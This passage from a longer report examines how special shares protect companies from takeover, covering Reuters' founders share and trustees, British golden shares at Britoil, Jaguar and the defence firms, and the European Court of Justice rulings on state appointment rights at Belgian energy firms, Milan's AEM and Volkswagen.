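| Total | 3,252 | 4,848 |

Without the founders share, the resolution would pass by 52 votes to 48. With it, the buyer's 20 votes make almost no difference, and the other shareholders decide the outcome. If the buyer owns a fraction a of the shares and everyone votes, the buyer has a/(a + 101(1 − a)) of the total vote. A buyer with 20% of the shares has about 0.25% of the vote, and would need just over 99% of the shares for a majority.

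Like a fixed-percentage share, the founders share cannot be diluted. But the formula multiplies the other shareholders' votes by a hundred, so it protects the principles only if those shareholders care about them. It will not stop a buyer if most of them want what the buyer wants.

### What happens at 30%

The articles address that problem with a second stage. The trustees can deliver a formal notice to the company if they have reasonable grounds to believe that an unapproved person has acquired, or is trying to acquire, 30% or more of the voting shares. They must also have concluded that the multiplied votes are not enough to uphold the principles. The notice needs only one trustee's signature, and the articles bar challenges on the ground that the trustees had no reasonable basis for it.

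After the notice, the founders share normally carries enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution, and the trustees decide how to cast them. The articles expressly let the founders share vote on electing and removing directors, and the trustees can call a shareholder meeting themselves, so they could replace the entire board in a hostile takeover. This is the closest the founders share comes to an appointment right, but it is temporary because the trustees must withdraw the notice once they believe that nobody unapproved holds or is seeking 30%.

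The calculation changes if a shareholder whom the trustees have approved also owns a large stake:

| Votes held by approved shareholders | Votes of the founders share after a notice |
|---|---|
| 35% or less | Enough to pass or defeat the resolution |
| More than 35%, but less than the majority needed | Enough to outvote the unapproved holder by one, or to complete the majority together with the approved shareholders, whichever is more |
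| At least the majority needed | None, if the approved shareholders vote as their terms of approval require |

Ordinary business requires half the votes, and major changes require two thirds. These rules were drafted with Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, in mind as the approved shareholder.

The founders share also carries vetoes that apply whether or not anyone has crossed a threshold. Under the 2008 articles, the company needed the trustees' written consent to change the rights of the founders share, buy it back, or create a new class of voting shares other than a narrow type of preference share. It also needed their consent to merge with an outside company, wind itself up, reorganise its business, or pay dividends in property, such as a subsidiary's shares, instead of cash.

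The company could still issue any number of common shares, which do not weaken the founders share. A new class with its own special votes would have been a much greater threat.

### Who appoints the trustees, and who elects the board

The trustees largely choose their successors. A nomination committee examines candidates and proposes them to the board of the founders share company, which makes the appointments. The committee's members include the chair and deputy chair of the trustees, three other trustees picked by the chair, and two people appointed after consultation with the European Court of Human Rights, who have historically been judges of the court. Press associations from Britain and Australia also have representatives on the committee. The Thomson Reuters board had one representative on it when the annual report appeared in March 2026.

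There must be between 14 and 18 trustees. They serve three-year terms and must leave after nine years. Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees* lists Michael Froman, a former US trade representative, and Ann Marie Lipinski, a former editor of the *Chicago Tribune*, among them. In January 2026 the founders share company announced that its board had chosen Stephen Toope, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge University, as its new chair (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

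This method keeps the controlling shareholder from packing the body that is supposed to watch it. But no outsider seems to have the power to replace trustees who become too accommodating. The Carlsberg Foundation's directors, by contrast, need the votes of an academy of scholars every five years.

None of this gives the trustees a say in who runs Thomson Reuters. Common shareholders elect its directors by a simple majority of the votes cast. According to Thomson Reuters' *Management Proxy Circular and Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026), Woodbridge owned about 71% of the common shares in April 2026. It told the company that it would vote for all 14 nominees, which settled the result before the meeting. Five of the nominees, including the chairman, David Thomson, were affiliated with Woodbridge, but a majority of the 14 counted as independent.

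The directors have a duty to pay "due regard" to the Trust Principles. Under the 2008 articles, it applies only as far as the proper use of their powers and their other duties allow. A director who favoured the shareholders in a difficult case could probably satisfy this duty by showing that the board had considered the principles seriously.

### The trustees approve a controlling shareholder

The hardest test of the founders share was an offer from the Canadian company Thomson that the Reuters board wanted to accept. On 8 May 2007 the two companies confirmed that they were discussing a combination. The terms valued each Reuters share at 705 pence, 43% more than its market price before the news, according to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson and Reuters in discussions to form global leader* (2007). Woodbridge would own about 53% of the combined company, more than three times the 15% limit, and one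 family would control Reuters.

The trustees could block the deal. The two companies had announced that it would not go ahead without the founders share company's support, and that they could not waive this condition. But if the trustees had refused, Reuters' shareholders would have lost the chance of a large premium, and the trustees would have had to explain why a principle from 1941 justified that loss.

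Four journalism unions from Britain and North America wrote to the trustees on 14 May, asking them to examine the deal closely and make sure it did not compromise Reuters' independence (Press Gazette, *Union concern over Thomson-Reuters merger*, 2007). The companies confirmed the merger the next day, with the trustees' backing. The unions accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses" through its principles (Press Gazette, *Reuters accused of betraying principles*, 2007). Staff also feared for their jobs, because the companies expected to save more than $500 million a year.

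Pehr Gyllenhammar, the Swedish businessman who then chaired the trustees, said that the commitments of the new company and Woodbridge would protect the principles (Newswatch's *Reuters trustees say sale won’t hurt journalism* (2007)). There were three main ones:

- The Trust Principles would apply to the whole combined company, including Thomson's businesses.
- The new company would keep the founders share and the company that held it.
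- Woodbridge would support the principles and use its votes to give effect to them.

In return, the trustees made Woodbridge an approved shareholder, which exempted it from the limits. The approval is irrevocable as long as the Thomson family controls Woodbridge. It does not seem to depend on the size of Woodbridge's stake, which has since risen from 53% to 71%.

Ellemann-Jensen, who was a trustee at the time, was blunter in 2014, saying that Reuters no longer had the resources to keep the leading position the fifth principle required. He recalled that French Impressionist paintings hung in the Fleet Street headquarters at his first meeting, but that the paintings were gone by the second and the building by the third. If the trustees had refused Thomson, he said, Reuters would have continued "down the drain".

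That may have been right, but the evidence he offered is thin. A company can sell its paintings and move to cheaper offices without being close to failure. At the time of the offer, Reuters still had 16,900 staff, including 2,400 journalists in 196 bureaux. Ellemann-Jensen was also defending a decision he had helped make. But the trustees knew much more about Reuters' finances than its critics did, and an independent agency that slowly shrank would not have served the principles well either.

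The interviewer was Barry May, a former Reuters correspondent who edits The Baron. May suggested that the Thomson deal had shown the trustees to be powerless when a buyer and a seller both wanted a transaction. After a long pause Ellemann-Jensen replied, "You've got a point there, of course," but he maintained that the trustees could have said no. He also recalled what he called a very good question from a young Chinese journalist at Reuters, who had asked how staff could be sure that the trustees would not break the first principle again.

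The reasoning behind the approval could justify a second exception. A wealthy bidder can nearly always argue that a struggling news agency needs its money, and the agency is most likely to attract such a bidder when it is struggling. The fifth principle gives the trustees a respectable reason to accept. The founders share gave the trustees a place in the negotiations and secured some useful promises, but it could not make them put independence ahead of growth.

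Because Woodbridge is an approved holder, ignoring the principles would not by itself give the trustees extra votes, which depend on the presence of an unapproved holder. The trustees would probably have to rely on Woodbridge's written promise to support the principles. Woodbridge also owns 71% of the shares, so no outsider can reach 30% unless Woodbridge sells.

To sell control, though, the family would in practice need the trustees' agreement. If Woodbridge sold its entire stake to a buyer the trustees had not approved, no approved shareholder would remain under the 2008 terms, and the trustees could give themselves enough votes to defeat the buyer's resolutions and choose the board. Few buyers would pay for 71% of a company on those conditions.

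### Two companies become one

Thomson and Reuters completed the deal in April 2008 and became a dual-listed company, two legally separate companies that had the same directors and operated as one business. Thomson Reuters Corporation was based in Toronto and Thomson Reuters PLC in London, and each had its own founders share. In 2009 the group decided to delist the London company and move all shareholders into the Canadian corporation.

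Michael Reupke, a former editor-in-chief of Reuters, noticed that the plan included cancelling the London company's founders share. In a letter to *The Baron*, he warned that this share was the only tool the trustees had. David Schlesinger, the editor-in-chief at the time, replied that the Canadian corporation also had a founders share, which would remain. The founders share company supported the change, according to The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009).

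Schlesinger was right, as one founders share still existed in the Canadian corporation in March 2026. But the danger Reupke identified was real, because the rights attached to a share can disappear with the company that issued it. If the group one day kept the London company instead, the 2008 articles allowed the Canadian founders share to lapse only if the trustees were satisfied that the arrangement substantially preserved their rights.

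The reorganisation left the trustees with an English company that holds a share in an Ontario one. In 2014, May asked Ellemann-Jensen, the chair of the trustees, about the legal basis of their powers, and he answered that it was English company law. When May asked whether that would have force in Canada, he said he was sure someone had covered the point. The share's rights are in the Ontario corporation's articles, so they should be enforceable there, but it is a little worrying that the chair did not know this.

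### The financial business goes, and the news business gets a contract

On 1 October 2018 Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its Financial & Risk business to investors led by the private equity firm Blackstone. This business supplied market data and trading systems to banks, and much of it came from the old Reuters. Thomson Reuters used $10 billion of the proceeds to buy back shares and make other payments to its shareholders (Thomson Reuters, 2018).

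The sale put the news agency's income at risk, because the financial business had been its most important customer inside the group. Bankers read Reuters news on the terminals that the business sold, and the new owners might have bought their news elsewhere or paid much less for it. So the sale included a thirty-year contract under which the financial business, renamed Refinitiv, would pay Reuters at least $325 million a year for news. London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) bought Refinitiv in 2021 and took over the contract. LSEG is now Thomson Reuters' largest customer and provides about 5% of its revenue, which suggests a payment of roughly $375 million in 2025.

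The 2018 sale also showed that the trustees' original vetoes did not clearly cover every threat. The 2008 articles did not list the sale of a division for cash, although the clause on reorganisations might have covered it. In 2014, May had asked Ellemann-Jensen what would happen if Thomson Reuters tried to sell the news agency itself. Ellemann-Jensen's "guess" was that the trustees would use the founders share to prevent it.

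An agreement between the founders share company, Thomson Reuters and Reuters, revised in December 2020, now requires the trustees' written consent for a sale of Reuters to an unrelated buyer and for any material acquisition or disposal by the agency. Reuters must remain a separate unit and put all the fees from the LSEG contract into its own business. It needs the trustees' approval to agree to changes that would reduce the annual fee or greatly raise its costs without reimbursement.

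Unlike the Footprint investors, the trustees have some protection against amendments to this contract, because the founders share company is a party to it. The company's articles also give its founders share a veto over the sale of Reuters, according to the annual report.

These terms deal with money more directly than the 1984 design did. A hostile takeover can end a news agency's independence, but even a friendly owner can weaken the agency if it stops funding it. The rule on the LSEG fees gives Reuters a large income that its parent cannot spend on legal software. But the rule does not guarantee the newsroom's total budget, and the contract will end in 2048.

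### What the trustees can block today

| Event | What the trustees can do |
|---|---|
| An unapproved holder reaches 15% | Multiply the other shareholders' votes |
| An unapproved holder has or seeks 30% | Use votes that can decide the outcome, alone or with approved shareholders |
| Thomson Reuters wants to sell Reuters | Refuse consent |
| Reuters plans a material acquisition or disposal | Refuse consent |
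| Reuters wants to accept a lower annual fee from LSEG | Refuse consent |
| Thomson Reuters wants to change the founders share or make certain changes to its share capital | Refuse consent |
| Reuters needs a new president or editor-in-chief | Give their views |
| Shareholders elect Thomson Reuters' directors | Nothing, unless an unapproved holder has triggered the extra votes |

If the founders share has a vote on any item at a shareholder meeting, the meeting cannot go ahead without the founders share company. The trustees could therefore delay a hostile resolution by staying away.

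Most of the decisions that shape a news agency are not in the table. Executives decide which bureaux to close, how many reporters to hire and what kinds of journalism to sell, and the trustees, who meet at least twice a year, can only ask questions. Ellemann-Jensen said the trustees were neither an ombudsman nor a court, and could not look into everything at a company with 60,000 employees. Thomson Reuters describes their duty as ensuring "to the extent possible" that the company follows the principles, and Ellemann-Jensen admitted that this phrase was there to protect the trustees.

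For example, Reuters has promised freedom from bias, but the columnists at Breakingviews, its commentary service, express strong opinions. Ellemann-Jensen told May that the trustees had discussed from the beginning whether the service was compatible with the principles. They had reached no conclusion, and he did not think the problem was serious enough to demand one. It may well be a minor problem, since readers can usually tell a column from a news report. But if the trustees had decided that Breakingviews breached the principles, it is not clear that any of their vetoes would have let them close it.

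### The Economist and The New York Times

Two other publishers have given their guardians more influence over who leads them. At the company that owns *The Economist*, independent trustees must approve the appointment of the editor and the company's chair, as well as transfers of the special shares that elect directors. The trustees do not elect directors, so their power is still a veto, but they can use it whenever the editor or chair is replaced. Reuters' trustees have only a right to be consulted about the editor, and decades may pass without a bidder for them to block.

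The New York Times Company gives one class of shareholders a true right to appoint directors. Holders of Class B shares elect about 70% of the board, and holders of the publicly traded Class A shares elect the rest. A trust for the Ochs-Sulzberger family holds nearly all the Class B shares, and the class makes up less than 1% of the company's capital. The right covers a proportion of the seats, so neither dilution nor a larger board weakens it.

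That gives the family continuous control of the board, which Reuters' trustees lack. The family can replace the chief executive over an ordinary disagreement about strategy. The arrangement protects the newspaper's independence as long as the family wants it to, but the family has its own money in the company, whereas Reuters' trustees have no dividends to lose when they turn down an offer.

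## Golden shares in British privatisations after 1982

In 1982, two years before Reuters created its founders share, the British government put a similar device into the constitution of Britoil, a state oil company it was about to sell. Ministers wanted to give up ownership of the companies they sold but keep some say over who took control of them, especially if the buyer was foreign. They called it a special share, though most people called it a golden share. By November 1998 the government had issued 51 of them and still held 20, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament.

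Each share had a face value of £1 and carried a veto. A Treasury minister described the usual terms in Hansard (1996). No person or group acting together could hold more than 15% of the company, and the board could cancel the votes on any shares above that limit. The company could change this rule only with a shareholders' resolution and the minister's written consent. The minister could give up the share at any time for its face value. Some companies, mainly in defence, had further rules on the nationality of directors, total foreign ownership and the sale of important assets. The share normally had no vote at general meetings and gave ministers no power over daily business.

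Ministers had two purposes for golden shares. In December 1987 they discussed Amersham International, a maker of radioactive materials for medicine, in letters kept among the Treasury's *BP Sale* papers (1987). Lord Young, the trade secretary, distinguished companies that had to stay British for strategic reasons from newly privatised ones that needed protection while they adjusted. Many golden shares of the second kind had an end date. The one in the car maker Jaguar would lapse on 31 December 1990, and the water companies' 15% limit ran for five years. Young thought the government should give up its golden share in Amersham sooner rather than later, and warned against letting such shares "acquire a protected status" through political caution.

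### Directors chosen by ministers

At two companies, British Telecom (BT) and British Aerospace, the share also gave the government the right to appoint directors. Ministers could appoint up to two BT directors, and four people had held those seats by 1993, according to Hansard (1993). British Aerospace had one government-appointed director at a time from May 1985.

Government-appointed directors had the same standing as the other directors. They typically served two-year terms, and the company paid them on the same basis as the rest of the board (Hansard 1990). As in Delaware, they had to act in the company's interests and not on a minister's orders, and there were too few of them to outvote the other directors. Their main use to the government was probably to question management in board meetings.

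The government made less and less use of the right. After September 1991 it had only one director at BT, Geoffrey Mulcahy, who was also on the board in his own right, and in 1993 it had no plans to fill the second seat. In July 1997 it announced that it would give up the whole share. Harrison (1997) reported in *Government abandons BT golden share* that the decision would make it easier for BT to get American regulators' approval for its planned merger with the American telephone company MCI. BT paid £1 for the share that September. In March 2002 the government also agreed to drop its right to appoint a director at BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, and no bidder or rival shareholder had taken either right away.

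### BP buys Britoil

Britoil's share, unlike the later ones, did not stop anyone from buying a large stake. Under article 71C of the company's constitution, the minister could outvote all the other shareholders on any resolution once someone made a formal offer for more than 50% of the shares or obtained control of that many. Hansard (1988) records that the minister could also call a shareholder meeting. A buyer could therefore own most of Britoil without controlling its board, much as an unapproved buyer could at Reuters.

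Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, told Parliament in March 1982 that these powers would be a "most formidable deterrent" to anyone seeking control whom the government considered unacceptable. The next day another minister, Hamish Gray, promised "effective safeguards for Britoil's independence" against any attempt to take voting control. Gray did not limit his promise to bidders the government considered unacceptable, a difference that became important six years later.

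In December 1987 BP, Britain's largest oil company, made an offer for some of Britoil's shares. On 16 December a Treasury official, D.J.L. Moore, gave Lawson, by then chancellor, a memo with five options:

- Keep the share and use it against every bidder.
- Announce that the share would end after a fixed period, perhaps two years.
- Announce a review after a similar period.
- Give up the share at once.
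- Judge each bid on its merits and let an acceptable one through.

Moore noted that Britoil had already had five years to establish itself, and that only the national interest could justify protecting it indefinitely. One option would have required a bidder to show that it would benefit Scotland, where Britoil had its headquarters.

Two days later the Treasury announced that "in present circumstances" it intended to use the share to prevent any bidder from gaining control of Britoil's board. BP kept buying, and by 1 February 1988 the American oil company Atlantic Richfield had agreed to sell its 24% stake in Britoil to BP, which would raise BP's holding from 29.8% to nearly 54%. According to Hansard (1988), Lawson told Parliament that the share had only ever been meant to stop "unacceptable" changes of control, and that whether BP was acceptable would depend on talks with the company. On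 4 February the government decided not to refer the takeover to the competition authority.

Lawson announced the outcome on 23 February, when BP held about 80% of the shares. The government would not use its powers as long as BP kept the promises set out in Hansard (1988). BP agreed to spend much more on exploration, put the headquarters of its British, Norwegian and Irish oil production business in Glasgow, and move 50 to 75 senior staff to Scotland. BP and the government would jointly choose Britoil's new chairman and most of its non-executive directors, while BP alone would nominate the chief executive and other executives.

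The government kept the share to enforce the agreement. If BP broke its word, Lawson said, ministers could dismiss Britoil's entire board and appoint another. John Smith, for the Labour opposition, called the arrangement a "pathetic exercise in window dressing" and pointed out that a subsidiary is not independent.

### Whether BP kept its promises

In 1989 BP announced 970 redundancies in Aberdeen and Glasgow. The House of Commons Energy Committee investigated and reported that December. According to McGregor, a parliamentary correspondent for *The Herald*, the committee found that BP had kept to the letter of its promise on jobs but was not convinced that it had acted fully in its spirit. Union representatives said that Scottish staff had lost their jobs to make room for people moving from London. BP replied that it employed many more people in Scotland than at the time of the takeover.

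The government was satisfied. On 20 July 1990 the energy minister Peter Morrison announced that it would give up the share, and gave the results reported in Hansard (1990):

| BP's promise in 1988 | Position in July 1990, according to the minister |
|---|---|
| Raise the recoverable reserves of Britoil's fields by at least 5% | Up 24.5%, or 67 million barrels |
| Spend £300–325 million a year on exploration by 1990, compared with about £200 million in 1988 | BP was confident of spending £310 million in 1990 |
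| Keep total staff in Aberdeen and Glasgow from falling because of the takeover | A net gain of just over 500 jobs |
| Run its British, Norwegian and Irish production business from Glasgow | Glasgow was head office for the whole of Europe |

BP beat the reserves target almost fivefold, which suggests that the target was not very demanding, although Morrison called the 1988 negotiation tough. The exploration figures were also disputed. BP's plan for 1990 counted 87 wells, of which BP would operate only 39. Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, objected that some would be on acreage that BP and Britoil no longer owned. Morrison replied that he had a categorical assurance that those wells would be drilled.

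The share had obtained some real commitments, but a greater weakness was that they lasted less than three years, extending only to 1990. The Energy Committee had recommended keeping the share for the time being and monitoring BP's drilling in 1991 and beyond. One MP said the committee's report had suggested that BP was bringing work forward into 1990, when the government would be counting it. Morrison replied that after 1990 BP would be free to operate like any other oil company.

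### Jaguar: the government steps aside early

The Jaguar share was meant to protect the company from unwelcome bids in its "formative years", a minister explained (Hansard, 1986). The government sold Jaguar in August 1984, and the 15% limit was to last a little over six years from then. By the autumn of 1989 the company faced new Japanese competitors and a downturn in America, and its chairman was talking to several possible partners.

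On 31 October 1989 Nicholas Ridley, the new trade secretary, told Parliament that he would agree to lift the limit if shareholders voted for it by a 75% majority. He said that nobody had asked him to do this and that uncertainty about his intentions was distorting everyone's decisions (Hansard, 1989). His announcement effectively removed the government's veto fourteen months early. Shareholders still had to approve the change, but they had an obvious reason to support a high offer.

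Ford offered $2.38 billion for Jaguar within days, or $13.32 a share, nearly twice Jaguar's earlier market value, according to Honest John's *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989). General Motors, the other main suitor, declined to bid and said Ford's price could not be justified.

Labour's trade spokesman, Bryan Gould, asked why Ridley had not first used the share to get guarantees from the bidders. Ridley said it was the board's job to protect the company's interests. He added that the share gave the government no control over factories or research, and that it would expire at the end of 1990, leaving him with nothing to bargain with.

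These reasons are not entirely convincing. Britoil's share gave ministers no direct control over exploration budgets either, yet BP made promises about them to avoid a fight over the board. A single bidder might have waited fourteen months for Jaguar's share to lapse, but each of these bidders risked losing the company to the other, so both stood to gain from a quick consent. Ridley had a stronger argument when he quoted Gould's own letters, which had urged the government to end the uncertainty. But one of those letters had also warned that waiting until the share expired might mean that "no assurances would be obtained".

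### A failed defence or a successful bargain?

The government let BP take over Britoil and Ford take over Jaguar, though its legal powers under the golden shares were intact. BP could not have outvoted the minister even with its 80% holding, and Ford could not have passed the 15% limit without Ridley's consent. Critics concluded that a golden share was worthless because ministers would not use it.

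Lawson argued that the Britoil share had served its purpose by giving the company five years of independence, keeping it out of foreign hands and obtaining promises from BP. Moore's memo partly supports this account. Written before BP had a majority, it described the 1982 safeguard as being only against "unacceptable changes in control", so Lawson did not invent that reading afterwards to excuse a retreat. It is less clear that the share kept foreigners out. Atlantic Richfield had bought almost a quarter of the company despite it, and may have sold to BP only because the price was good.

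If the aim of Britoil's golden share was to give ministers bargaining power, Lawson's case is the stronger one. The share did not deter BP from buying control, but it made BP negotiate afterwards. Anyone who had relied on Gray's promise of independence had good reason to feel misled. Jaguar received the time it was promised, except for the last fourteen months, but the government chose not to bargain.

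Unlike the Carlsberg Foundation's directors, ministers had no charter that obliged them to keep control. Lawson had promised only to use the Britoil share for as long as the national interest required, and to inform Parliament before giving it up. The government believed strongly in free markets and thought many companies would do better with a rich partner, so it was never likely to defend their independence for its own sake.

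### Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems

The government has kept its golden shares in two defence companies since the 1980s. Rolls-Royce makes aircraft engines and the reactors for the Royal Navy's submarines, while BAE Systems makes warships, submarines and combat aircraft. The table gives the terms of the shares from each company's *Annual Report 2025*.

| | BAE Systems | Rolls-Royce |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ownership | No foreign person or group acting together may have more than 15% of the votes | The limit for an individual foreign shareholding is 15% of the votes |
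| Directors | A majority must be British, as must the chief executive and any executive chair | The company needs the minister's consent to change its rules on directors' nationality |
| Sale of assets | No veto listed | The minister must consent to the sale of all or a material part of the nuclear propulsion business or of the group's assets |
| Vote at general meetings | None | None |
| How the share can end | The minister can have it redeemed for £1 or converted into one ordinary share | The government can have it redeemed for £1 at any time |

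These terms are looser than the original ones. In 1985 foreigners together could own no more than 15% of British Aerospace, and all its directors had to be British, according to Hansard (1985). By 2002 the limit on total foreign ownership was 49.5%. Foreign holdings exceeded that limit in April that year, when they reached 49.86% of BAE, according to BAE Systems' *Level of Foreign-held Shares* (2002).

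Hansard (2002) records that the government had agreed a month earlier to abolish the limit on total foreign ownership at both companies. It also reduced the nationality requirement, so that only a simple majority of each board, including the chief executive and any executive chair, had to be British. Rolls-Royce had previously needed a board that was 75% British. Both companies could now raise as much money as they liked from foreign investors, but no single foreign investor or group could still hold more than 15%. Like Carlsberg's foundation, the government stopped restricting the supply of capital while keeping its protection against a change of control.

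This flexibility helps explain why the shares have lasted, but they have probably lasted mainly because the government still wants what they protect. Britain needs submarine reactors whichever party is in power, whereas the case for sheltering a newly private company weakens every year. Having no end date did not guarantee that a share would last. The share in the telecommunications company Cable and Wireless had none, but ministers gave it up in February 2002 so that the company could buy and sell businesses without their consent (Hansard, 2002). The European Court of Justice ruled against the share in the airports operator BAA in 2003.

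Neither defence company has faced a buyer that acquired most of its shares first and negotiated afterwards, as BP did at Britoil. The 15% limit makes that almost impossible for a foreign company. But the limit does not apply to British buyers, so stopping a British company from doing the same would require some other means, such as competition or national security law.

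## European court rulings on states' rights to appoint directors, 2000 to 2013

British ministers gave up many of their golden shares by choice, but the one in the airports operator BAA broke European law. Other governments in the European Union had kept similar powers over companies they sold, and several had also reserved seats on the boards. From 2000 the European Court of Justice, the union's highest court, ruled on a series of complaints about these powers. Szabados, in *Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice* (2015), names a case about Belgian energy companies as the only exception to the court's strict approach.

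The court applied the same test to all of these powers, including those that did not come from a share. An act of parliament gave the German authorities their seats at Volkswagen, and the city of Milan got its seats through a company's articles of association.

### Free movement of capital

The EU treaty prohibits restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and between member states and other countries. An investor in Madrid should be able to buy shares in a Lisbon company as freely as a Portuguese investor can. The rule covers both people who buy shares purely as a financial investment and those who want a large enough stake to take part in running the company. A national measure is a restriction if it is likely to deter investors from other member states, even if it treats foreigners and locals alike.

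A state's special rights easily meet this definition. If the state has more influence than its stake would normally give it, other shareholders have less than they paid for, and someone who wants control may not buy. Small investors may also pay less for shares in a company if a minister can veto a profitable deal.

A state can still justify a restriction if the measure serves a recognised public interest, such as public security, and goes no further than necessary. A state that relies on public security must point to "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". Investors must also have precise criteria for when the state may use its power, and a court must be able to review how the state uses it.

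The European Commission brought most of the cases. It had warned governments in 1997 that both vetoes over company decisions and rights to appoint directors could breach the treaty.

### Belgium: government representatives without votes

In 1994 Belgium provided for a golden share in each of two energy companies it was privatising, the pipeline owner SNTC and the gas distributor Distrigaz. According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the companies had to notify the energy minister before they sold, pledged or changed the use of their main pipelines or other strategic assets. At SNTC, the minister then had 21 days to object.

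The share also let the minister appoint two government representatives to each board, who could advise the other directors but not vote. If they thought a board decision conflicted with the country's energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, which became final if the minister did not annul it within eight working days. A board that had invited the representatives to its meeting therefore knew within twelve working days whether its decision was final.

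The Commission argued that a veto could not guarantee supplies, because blocking the sale of a pipeline does not bring gas into the country. It suggested that Belgium encourage long-term supply contracts, license the companies or set precise standards for them. The court was not convinced that contracts or licences would allow a fast enough reaction in a crisis. It thought precise standards might restrict the companies more than a right to object in specific situations.

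The court upheld both shares on 4 June 2002, mainly because of the limits on the minister's power. The companies did not need prior permission to act, so the minister had to take the initiative, and quickly. The power covered only strategic assets and management decisions about them, and the minister could use it only when energy policy was under threat. Belgium also told the court that the minister had to give formal reasons, which a company could challenge in court. The Commission did not dispute this.

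On the same day, the court rejected France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, although France had a very similar aim. The French minister had to approve any shareholding above certain limits in advance. The court accepted that securing oil supplies in a crisis was a legitimate aim but found the rules too vague and the minister's discretion too broad, according to European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’* (2002).

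The Belgian ruling gives only limited support to a state's right to appoint directors. The two representatives were closer to observers who could go directly to the minister, and they could not have outvoted the board. Belgium had told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used its special rights, so the court judged the text of the decrees without any record of how ministers applied them.

Britain had intervened in the case on Belgium's side. Less than a year later, in May 2003, the court ruled against Britain's golden share in BAA.

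### Milan: a right that the shareholders had approved

The city of Milan set up AEM, a gas and electricity distributor, in 1996 and kept 51% of it after listing it on the stock exchange in 1998. In February 2004 the city council decided to reduce this stake to 33.4%, but only if AEM first amended its articles to let the city keep control of the board after giving up its majority.

They relied on article 2449 of the Italian Civil Code, which allowed a company's articles to give a public shareholder the power to appoint directors. Only the public body could remove the directors it had appointed. At AEM the city could fill seats in proportion to its stake, up to a quarter of the board, and could also vote when shareholders elected the other directors from competing lists. On a board of eight, for example, the city could appoint two directors and would need only three of the remaining six for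 a majority. The Italian court that heard the case found that the two rights together gave the city an absolute majority of appointments.

Consumer associations and small shareholders challenged the plan, arguing that nobody would want to buy a large stake in a company they could not control, which would reduce the value of everyone else's shares. A regional court suspended the council's decision, but Italy's Council of State reversed the suspension. It reasoned that the council's right was a civil-law right of one shareholder, which made it very different from a golden share. The regional court still had doubts and asked the European court for guidance.

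Milan argued mainly that AEM's shareholders had approved the appointment right themselves, at a general meeting in April 2004. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Federconsumatori and Others v Comune di Milano* (2007) for two reasons. First, only public bodies could obtain such a right under article 2449, so a private shareholder with 33.4% of AEM could not have asked the meeting for the same right. Second, future investors would find the right almost impossible to remove, because amending the articles of association generally took more than a simple majority. At AEM, nobody could repeal the right as long as the city kept its 33.4%.

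The European court counted it against Milan that the city's right to appoint directors was hard to repeal. An appointment right in the articles could outlast the shareholding that originally justified it, and an investor might have to buy far more of the company than usual to remove it. Under Delaware law, a founder who wants to protect a mission body's seats will try to make them similarly hard to repeal.

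The court discussed justification only briefly. A state may sometimes need influence over a privatised company that provides a public service. But article 2449 attached no conditions to the right to appoint directors, so Italy could not show that the right was limited to cases where the state had such a need.

The court objected to a law that let a public body obtain control out of proportion to its stake. It did not rule against all director appointments by cities. A city with a third of the shares would have a better case if it appointed a third of the directors and had no vote on the others, though the court did not have to decide that question.

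### Volkswagen: the seats reserved for public authorities

When West Germany privatised Volkswagen in 1960, the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each kept 20% of the carmaker. A special act, the Volkswagen law, let each appoint two members of the supervisory board, which in a German company appoints and oversees the executives. Each kept this right as long as it owned any shares.

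The law also barred any shareholder from casting more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned. Important decisions that need a 75% majority at other German companies needed 80% at Volkswagen, so a shareholder with 20% could block them.

The Commission sued in 2005 and won on 23 October 2007. The European Court of Justice gave its reasons in a press release, *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007). General company law would have let the two authorities together appoint at most three members of the supervisory board, but the Volkswagen law let them appoint four. The court also objected that this right did not depend on the size of their stakes. Lower Saxony could have sold all but one of its shares and still filled two seats.

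A right to appoint a fixed number of directors protects its holder against dilution. This was one of the court's objections, because the less an appointment right depends on the amount invested, the more it reduces the influence of the shareholders who supply the money.

The court accepted that either voting rule alone might help or harm any shareholder, but it considered the two together. In combination, they limited a bidder to 20% of the votes and let Lower Saxony block important decisions with a 20% stake. This gave the authorities considerable influence for a smaller investment than general law would have required.

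Germany argued that the law protected workers, minority shareholders and jobs. The court did not dispute that a state may pursue these aims, but it found that Germany had failed to explain why they required public authorities to have a special position at Volkswagen. Germany's argument about minority shareholders was plausible for the 20% voting cap, which stops one large owner from dominating the others, but it is harder to see why protecting them would require four board seats for government nominees.

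After the ruling, the law was still an obstacle for Porsche when it tried to take over Volkswagen in 2008, according to Just Auto. The bid failed, and Volkswagen eventually bought Porsche.

Germany amended the law in December 2008 but kept one of the provisions that the Commission had attacked.

| Provision of the Volkswagen law | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the supervisory board | Two each for the federal government and Lower Saxony | Abolished |
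| Most votes that one shareholder can cast | 20% | No limit |
| Majority for important decisions | 80% | 80% |

The Commission thought that Germany should have repealed all three, so it sued again. It asked for a penalty of more than €282,000 for each day that Germany failed to comply, according to the European Court of Justice's *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013).

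The court dismissed the case on 22 October 2013. Its reasoning, quoted in Hamilton (2013), depended on the exact words of its 2007 judgment, in which it had found fault with the 80% majority only in combination with the cap on votes. Germany had repealed the cap, so it had complied with the judgment.

This was a narrow victory. Agence Europe's *Moves to reject Commission's action on VW law* reports that the Advocate General, the court's adviser in the case, had pointed out that the only question was whether Germany had complied with the first judgment. Nobody had asked the court whether a law that lowers the blocking threshold for one company would breach the treaty by itself.

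Lower Saxony therefore kept its power to block important decisions with a 20% stake, while shareholders in other German public companies would need 25%. Its premier, Stephan Weil, expressed "great joy" at the result, according to *EU Top Court Holds Up State's Say In Volkswagen*. With the cap gone, a buyer with 70% of the shares could win any ordinary vote, but for decisions that require 80% it would still need Lower Saxony to support it or be absent.

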